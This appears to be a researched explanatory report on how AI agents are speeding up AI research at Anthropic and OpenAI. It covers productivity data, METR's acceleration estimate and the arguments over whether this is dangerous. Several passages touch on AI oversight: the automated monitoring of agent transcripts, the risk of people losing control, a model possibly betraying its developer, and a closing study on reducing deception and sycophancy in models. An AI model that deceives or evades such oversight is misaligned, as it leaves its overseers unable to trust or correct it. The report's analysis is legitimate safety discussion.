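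The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 employees in its research teams, staff estimated that they produced four times as much using the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

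Some of the new code raises the share written by AI without replacing anyone's work. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, so in practice nobody would have done it.

Many people at Anthropic thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, though not everyone agreed. The company also uses another Claude model to judge how often Claude finishes a coding session without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks the rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tried one setting after another, found the debugging option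 that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days.

Tasks like this are open-ended because nobody knows the solution in advance, but they have a clear test of success, which is whether the jobs stop crashing.

### Running experiments

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible without breaking it. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

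Anthropic points out that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already optimised the code for frontier models, so companies can't expect their real training runs to become 52 times as fast. Comparing models is more informative, because every model gets the same task. In less than a year, Claude went from roughly matching a few hours of skilled work to far exceeding it on this task, which is scored by how fast the code runs.

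Everyday research tasks give agents more trouble. OpenAI published estimates in November of how often its agents finish them without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model. The last figure is a reason not to conclude from Anthropic's 80% that coding is nearly automated, because an agent can write almost every line of a program and still fail unless a person catches its mistakes.

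In its September report, OpenAI found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier made these judgments, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. The count treats a one-line correction the same as a complete change of plan, so it shows that people remained involved but not how much they contributed.

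OpenAI expects its automated research intern to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but its definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. An intern who finished about a third of day-long assignments unaided would be useful, but would also take up a lot of someone's time.

Researchers evidently find the agents worth using. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour day of human labour, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been lower than the human total. Running time doesn't measure output, since an agent can spend eight hours on a dead end or do a day's work in one hour. The median researcher's daily AI use rose from $600 in August to $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents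 for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These choices were hypothetical, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

### A research problem with a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which Claude-powered agents ran a whole research project rather than a single experiment. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety that matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

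Researchers on the project measured a method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong one could get 80%, a method that closes half the gap brings the strong model to 70%.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%. In the example, the researchers would get 64.6% of answers correct and the agents 79.4%. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and designed every experiment themselves.

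The agents also worked far longer, for 800 hours in total, while two people working normal hours put in about 80 in a week. This makes the comparison less fair, but it matters less to a company, because the 800 hours cost only about $18,000 in compute and a company can run many agents at once. Two other caveats are more serious. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always knew whether an idea had helped.

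### Choosing the next step

Most research has no such score, so researchers have to judge for themselves what to try next. Planning makes up a tiny share of the output of OpenAI's agents, but this doesn't establish that they do little of it, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. A decision to abandon a project takes a sentence, while the code for a new one may take thousands of lines, so planning would be a small fraction of the text even if agents did all of it.

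Anthropic tested judgment more directly. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, it picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

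Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, so the result does not show that Claude now has better judgment than they do. As a check, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 other moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time after poor human choices and 20% after strong ones, it would win more than half the time overall only if more than about two thirds of researchers' choices were poor. That seems unlikely for some of the best-paid researchers in the world. This calculation is crude because it ignores choices that were neither poor nor strong.

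The judging may also favour the models. The judge knew that the researcher's idea had not worked, while the model's idea was untested and only had to look promising. This affects every model tested, so the rise from 51% to 64% still suggests improvement. With 129 cases, however, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

### A research question without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an independent team (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents have to make all of these choices themselves. The team used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other concerned a type of model that works with tables, and how to detect when the data it receives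 has changed in character.

The team gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and web access. Nobody had published the answers, so the agents could not look them up. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

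This is a stricter test than ordinary peer review, which AI-written papers have occasionally passed. A developer can submit many such papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. Review decisions are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

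The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but had no complaints about the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed technical help only with a bug in the software that connected them to the model. Before the test, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

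The agents started with good ideas, similar to those the original authors had tried first, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the deadline, and wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings contained no usable signal. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, said it was "a huge leap" to conclude this from a few failed attempts.

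The agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's index and session success rates, which also depend on AI judges, although rating how staff do a task is different from reviewing a paper.

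Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the company's agent software. This agent made most of the same mistakes. It found a better dataset but spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best idea.

The study has limitations, but they are unlikely to have turned a good paper into a 1 out of 6. The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them toward writing up a failure. Some of the team's leading members disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and the team published the expert reviews so that others could check its interpretation.

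The models tested are a bigger limitation. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited the frontier AI research abilities of its public version, Fable 5. OpenAI's agents nearly tripled their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks between March and October, so a failure by mid-2026 models may not be a good guide to how 2027 models will perform. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

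Claude did very well on the weak-supervision project and badly on these two. The agents had to devise their own experiments in all three, but only the weak-supervision project gave them a score after each attempt showing how close they were. How much the failures matter for self-improvement depends on how much of frontier AI development has such a score, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. A company that wants a training program to run faster, or a model to do better on a test, already has one. It doesn't need a publishable paper, and many small gains in speed or test results could add up to a much better model. But someone has to decide which scores are worth improving and notice when a higher score no longer means a better model.

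### What people still do

In late 2026, the human part of AI research is mostly deciding and checking. People choose directions, decide on releases, define what counts as success, step in when a long task goes wrong, and recognise when an approach has failed. OpenAI says the time its staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, partly because it hired new people and partly because existing researchers moved to this work.

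A few senior researchers can set the direction for any number of agents, but the amount of checking grows with the amount of work the agents produce. Checking could therefore need many more people than deciding, unless AI systems do the checking too. To a large extent, they already do. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Its automated monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity a week for further review, Raj reports, and passes about 50 of them on to a person.

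## Is AI progress faster because of it?

An AI system can write most of a company's code without making the company's models improve any faster. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. Even where agents save time, writing code may not have been what held the project up. A researcher who gets a program in ten minutes instead of two days still has to wait for chips to run it on and work out what the result means. By Amdahl's law, if coding took up a third of a project's time, even instant coding would make the project only one and a half times as fast.

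The speed-up from AI is the rate of progress with AI help divided by the rate without it. Researchers can roughly measure the first rate but can't observe the second, because no frontier AI company will stop using its agents for a year to measure it. Until recently, the best substitutes for a direct comparison were trials with individual programmers and surveys of staff.

### Why self-reports mislead

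In early 2025, METR gave experienced open-source developers real tasks from projects they knew well and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to Edge's *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, but the developers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The tools of early 2025 could not work alone for hours, and people who know a project well have less to gain from help. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the design became increasingly hard to run. Developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the sample left out the tasks on which AI helps most. It is also unclear how many hours each task took when someone ran several agents at once. METR thinks developers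 now get more out of AI than they did in early 2025, but the trial no longer gives a reliable figure. The original trial is still a good reason to distrust surveys, because developers' sense of their speed differed from their measured times.

METR's *Featured Research* page also lists a METR survey that asked 349 technical workers how many times more valuable AI had made their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2, though METR says there are reasons to doubt a gain that large. Still, asking about value is better than asking how productive people feel, since someone who quickly finishes many unimportant tasks may feel very productive.

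In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, which argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The survey had too few respondents, and its questions were too coarse and framed in ways that could influence the answers. METR also doubted that people's confidence about such things matches how often they are right. It had more information than the public because Anthropic had shown it the list of questions and details of the follow-up with participants, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. These faults don't all bias the results in the same direction, so simply halving the figures staff report wouldn't correct for them.

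Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, examined that figure in an April 2026 post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On a straightforward reading, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in one, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood thought a gain of this kind very unlikely. Its low-confidence guess was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

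By October, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The numbers come from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered them very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because making individuals more productive does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

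### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The alternative is to look at how quickly the models improve and ignore what people say about their productivity. METR staff did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on 5 November.

Anthropic gave METR far more information than outsiders usually get. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, historical data on the efficiency of the company's algorithms, spending on agents, headcount, and forecasts of how a future model would score. It also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, METR says the two employees it worked with most closely were probably the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration.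 But as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models. Anthropic also withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens that METR mostly used for data analysis. The work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

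METR had not expected a marked acceleration. It reasoned that research has diminishing returns and that progress depends heavily on growing compute. To double the pace anyway, a company would have to enormously increase some input other than compute.

### How much faster the scores rise

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI includes internal tests that outsiders cannot run, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index. METR plotted the score of each Anthropic model against time and compared the slope before October 2025 with the slope since then.

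| Comparison | Pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Anthropic's models gained about as many points in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before. METR's trend line rises by 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The earlier pace must therefore have been about 15 points a year.

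The first row looks more precise than it is. An interval like this normally accounts for the scatter of points around the two lines, but assumes that two straight lines meeting in October 2025 are the right shape. The second row shows how the estimate can change when METR varies some of those choices, for example by leaving out certain tests or models. Most of the variants still gave a result near 2, so the 1.1 is an outlier.

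The estimate in the last row comes from METR staff weighing everything they had seen, including the redacted evidence. It is wider because it covers the whole improvement in Anthropic's models at well-specified tasks, rather than one index. The team disagreed, and METR attributes the estimate to most of the staff who worked on the project.

The estimate includes data from three unreleased models, which the report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Their data matters because the earlier figure, a 1.7-times acceleration published in the document for Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5, did not include all of it.

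Before the summer, there had been even less to suggest a lasting change. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered the possibility that AI had tripled the pace of Anthropic's research, and found other explanations for Mythos Preview's high scores more plausible. In August, Anthropic still told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. As Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes, the private version of that report was less sure, and METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97. So part of the apparent reversal between August and November is the difference between "less than 2" and "about 2". (Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed its own threshold for such a doubling, according to Rodriguez.)

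Data from publicly available models are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace, as thezvi concedes. The evidence against this comes from newer models that outsiders can't test. Those models appear as three separate points on a graph, but they may not be three independent pieces of evidence. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share their dates with public models and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress on METR's trend. Each could be another version of the public model with the same date.

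### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

Faster growth in compute was the obvious possible explanation for the acceleration, since compute has driven much of AI progress so far. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas, and it is confident that this was not the cause. Anthropic's models still get better partly because it uses more and more compute. But if compute had been growing at a similar rate before October 2025, that growth would explain a steady rise in scores, not a steeper one.

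METR also considered a hiring spree, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have set off the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, not 1.8 or 2 times. With the earlier pace set at 1 and the current pace at 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. Without AI, the pace would therefore be 1.2, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. If the pace has risen only to 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3. Both results would be slightly higher if they included the help AI was already giving before October 2025.

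There is little published evidence for the 80% figure. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their areas a lot. One said they had found promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. The timing is also consistent with AI having contributed, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Interviewees also reported "signs of life" of AI systems making important contributions to model training by themselves, but people still do the research with AI assistance, and the systems cannot yet make highly significant contributions without them.

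The timing is weaker evidence for METR's case than it first seems, because a tool that arrives in October can't have sped up the research behind a model released that same month. People first have to learn to use the tool, then make discoveries with it, and then build those discoveries into a new model. If AI is the cause, scores should start rising faster some months after the tools get good. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and thinks AI's role has grown since.

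This makes the single straight line after October 2025 harder to explain. If other causes produced much of the early acceleration and AI produces most of it now, either those causes faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, which would be a coincidence, or the pace is still rising and the straight line doesn't show it. A rising pace is possible, because one year of data from a few models isn't enough to tell a straight line from a gentle upward curve, and METR did see signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months.

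METR also looked for limits that might soon stop the acceleration, and found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. If this is right, it might be the most important finding in the report, because there are strong theoretical reasons to expect such limits. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current one.

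### What Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and did so extensively. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. METR says Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR's conclusions depend on the redacted information. It kept the right to disclose whether they did, and that Anthropic had made redactions.

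Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also called the information commercially sensitive. Both reasons are believable, but a reader can't tell which one explains any particular redaction.

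The hidden evidence is not necessarily strong. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together. METR also acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. That gives it a reason to be polite about the redactions, but no obvious reason to overstate how fast Anthropic is moving.

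### Is it really twice as fast?

Toby Ord interprets the published scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. A straight line drawn through such a jump will be too steep. According to Rodriguez, Ord estimates an acceleration of about 1.4 times after allowing for the jump.

Progress at 1.4 times the earlier pace of about 15 points a year would be about 21 points a year, compared with the 29 on METR's line. The jump would have to supply the other 8 points, or roughly half a year of progress at the old pace. A jump of that size is quite plausible. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview written before METR's study, estimated that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Todd had suggested that Mythos was about five times as large as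 earlier models, because it cost about five times as much to use.

dprkay tried something similar and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep. A jump without any change of slope does not fit. So these alternative readings reduce METR's figure without removing the acceleration.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, replied that the test scores are not the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This answers Ord if one trusts METR, but the argument then depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR's confidence about compute doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic's total training compute could have grown steadily while a larger share of it went into one unusually big model. The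 published report does not show whether that happened.

Comparing Anthropic with other companies also gives a figure of 1.4 times, but for unrelated reasons. Anthropic's acceleration looked smaller when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the later rise was only catching up. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models, in which case the comparison would understate its progress.

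Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked part of this with public data. Rodriguez reports that he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but came away convinced. But public data can only test whether Anthropic's models have improved faster, not whether AI was the reason.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist agrees that Anthropic sped up but offers a different explanation. The best score on Epoch's public index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models accounted for that acceleration. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

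This would explain why the industry as a whole has not accelerated twice. If coding agents had doubled the pace of progress after reasoning models had already doubled it, the best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fits this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of the four measures it examined.

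I think this is the most serious objection to the attribution, because it doesn't depend on hidden evidence and it explains both companies.

This argument is weaker for 2026. METR grants that other causes contributed heavily in late 2025, and reasoning training could well have been one of them. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about whether AI assistance has since become the main cause. METR says internal evidence supports the view that it has, while nostalgebraist has only the public scores.

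### Easy grading and messy work

All of these estimates concern well-specified tasks that a computer or another model can grade, typically coding problems with a right answer. AI systems learn such tasks most easily, so progress on them may be faster than on work that is harder to define. Anthropic's tests are also becoming saturated, meaning that models already score near the top and the remaining differences between their scores are less informative.

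The index can also be too low. METR notes that mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems. A model that goes from 90% to 95% on a test may have gained an ability that the test does not measure.

Ramez Naam, a writer who is sceptical of forecasts of imminent superintelligence, thinks real work is a better guide than tests. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. It focuses on the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's chart of time horizons is based on automatically graded tests. Naam finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than the chart and the forecasts built on it suggest. At 80% reliability,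 the time horizon for real work at OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied, so the gap between forecast and real-world performance is widening.

OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks when working without help, so the tasks they can complete 80% of the time must be well under two hours long. Measuring only this 80% horizon can miss most of their recent gains on longer tasks. However, 80% is closer to the reliability a company would need before it could leave an agent unsupervised.

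Naam's data are compatible with METR's finding. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not released the kind of detail that OpenAI has. More importantly, METR found that Anthropic's research had sped up mainly through AI assistance. An agent that fails half its tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if failures are easy to spot and the researcher can try again. So research could be going twice as fast even while agents remain unreliable on their own.

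His argument is stronger against the next claim, that a doubled pace will lead to full automation within a year or two. A closed loop needs systems that can reliably do long, poorly specified work without people stepping in when they fail, and the evidence of this from real work is much less impressive than the test scores.

### When might AI research be automated?

Forecasts made before METR's report varied widely. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a simple model in which AI systems do 99% of AI research by about 2032. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also set before the report, is a company goal rather than a neutral prediction. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a speed-up of the size METR found arrives in early 2027, so on that one measure Anthropic is a few months ahead of a forecast that many people considered extreme.

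Todd, who doubted the feedback loop in the spring, has since extrapolated Anthropic's automation index. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. thezvi quotes this as a separate way of reaching the same conclusion as METR's report. But the index has a short history, and its jump between February and August may exaggerate the underlying change.

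After the report, several people moved their forecasts earlier. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He now says he was seriously wrong, and that the report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, within one to two years. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies build it within the next year. Superintelligence goes beyond automated research, so people who make these forecasts presumably expect research to be automated even sooner.

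In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published the day after the report, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Her extrapolation depends mainly on the acceleration compounding. If the time needed for each step kept halving, the total would be very short, as in Solomonoff's thought experiment, but METR measured only one change of pace, which does not show that others will follow. OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, and on nostalgebraist's reading it has stayed at about the new rate since.

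Naam has not moved closer to those who expect fast progress. He argues that extrapolating from tests was reasonable when nobody had data on real work, but that forecasters should now stop doing it. He and Cotra would expect different results from the next few models. If the acceleration compounds, Anthropic's scores should soon rise faster than 29 points a year, and agents should need rescuing noticeably less often. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will, within weeks, publish its own analysis of its pace.

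## Why is it considered dangerous?

Faster AI research would bring forward both the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, and its dangers. The main worry is that safety work would not speed up as much, and that the people responsible for it would understand less and less of what they were overseeing.

This worry has spread well beyond the theorists who first raised it. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that a White House national security memorandum, the EU's AI Act and public statements by the leading AI companies all name self-improving AI as a key concern. The most prominent warning so far is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, alongside Hinton and Bengio. The company authors signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news report *Ερευνητές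 ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026), and their employers continue to automate research.

The paper describes three dangers. AI systems might improve faster than society can adapt. People might lose oversight of AI research and eventually control of the systems it produces, with human extinction as the most extreme outcome. And a company or state might turn a small lead into one so large that nothing could constrain it. The paper uses data to assess whether an intelligence explosion would occur, but it argues for the dangers mostly from general principles and describes those dangers as uncertain.

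### How many researchers are worried?

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk from AI worse. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. Concentration of power came up in six interviews, as did the prospect that people would lose their jobs or their relevance. One professor expected companies to need fewer researchers.

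The sample can't show how common these views are in the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Most of the others had written about automated research or taken part in workshops on related subjects. People who already worry about a topic are probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it.

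Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Most participants who expressed little concern were also academics. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss these scenarios at work. Academics said that in their culture scepticism is a sign of competence, and talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crank. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a frontier company, and a company that needs investors has a reason to exaggerate. Better information and biased selection could both produce this split, and the interviews can't separate their effects.

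Sixteen of the interviews also contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 of the 25 researchers expressed such doubts and still rated automated research among the most severe risks. The two views are compatible because several arguments for danger require only a lasting speed-up in progress, and some would apply even without any speed-up.

### Less time for each advance

The simplest argument is about time:

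1. Making an advance in AI safe takes testing, lawmaking and public debate, and each of these takes time.
2. Automated research shortens the time between advances.
3. So society will do less of this work per advance, and will leave more dangers unaddressed.

If a year of AI progress takes three months, there is a quarter of the time to test models and pass laws for the same amount of progress. Suppose a company now produces an improved model every six months and spends six weeks testing each one. At four times the pace, the next model would be ready about when testing ends. At ten times the pace, the company would have replaced the model twice before the test results were in. A law that takes two years to pass would, at four times the pace, arrive after eight years' worth of progress at today's rate.

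The first premise is only partly true, because AI systems can also speed up some protective work. Chan and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity, where attack and defence both happen largely on computers and might keep pace with each other, although defenders often still need people to approve and install a fix. The second premise may already be true on a small scale, since METR's estimate implies that the time per advance at Anthropic has halved.

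Attack and defense are less evenly matched in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. A model that can help design a pathogen might also arrive before anyone has good safeguards against misuse. The argument is therefore strongest where protection depends on physical work or on people reaching agreement. Ord adds that progress may move faster than deliberation inside the AI company itself.

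Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", reply that AI affects society only as fast as people and institutions put it to use, which is much slower than models improve. A hospital that wants to use a new system has to change how its staff work, satisfy regulators and find out what goes wrong. Even if models improved ten times as fast, hospitals would not adopt them ten times as fast. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* draws the same distinction, and its author suspects that many of these barriers would survive even much better models. Chan and colleagues partly agree, saying that even systems far better than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

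Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that faster AI research would transform most jobs within months, but it is less reassuring about dangers that don't depend on adoption. A criminal can use a model to attack a hospital's computers whether or not the hospital has adopted it, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately. Slow institutions can add to the danger because they take longer to deliver vaccines and security fixes.

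### Safety research may fall behind

A second argument says that automation will help some kinds of research more than others:

1. AI systems are best at research in which a computer can quickly score each attempt.
2. Research that makes models more capable has more such scores than alignment research.
3. So automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research.
4. So companies will build powerful models before anyone knows how to make them safe.

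The first premise fits the evidence so far. Claude did far better on the weak-supervision project, which had a score, than on the two conference questions, which did not.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Researchers who work on capabilities can usually measure progress directly, for example by a model's results on mathematics problems. But a company that wants to know whether a powerful model would betray it when the stakes are high cannot safely find out by giving the model the chance. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about how the powerful model would behave in that situation. People's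 judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, so training AI systems to win people's approval would not make them reliable on those tasks.

Alignment research could get faster and still fall behind capability research. If automation made capability research four times as fast and alignment research twice as fast, each advance in capability would come with half as much alignment research as it does today.

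The AI systems that speed up capability research can also do safety research. They may still speed up capability research more than alignment research, because its results are usually easier to score, but this difference is one of degree. Some capability research is also hard to score, such as the search for an entirely new way of training models, and some alignment research has clear scores. The imbalance also depends partly on how many agents and how much compute companies choose to give alignment research.

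### Can AI systems do the safety research?

An August 2026 study from Anthropic is the best test of that reply so far. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, inventing facts, and helping with disguised harmful requests.

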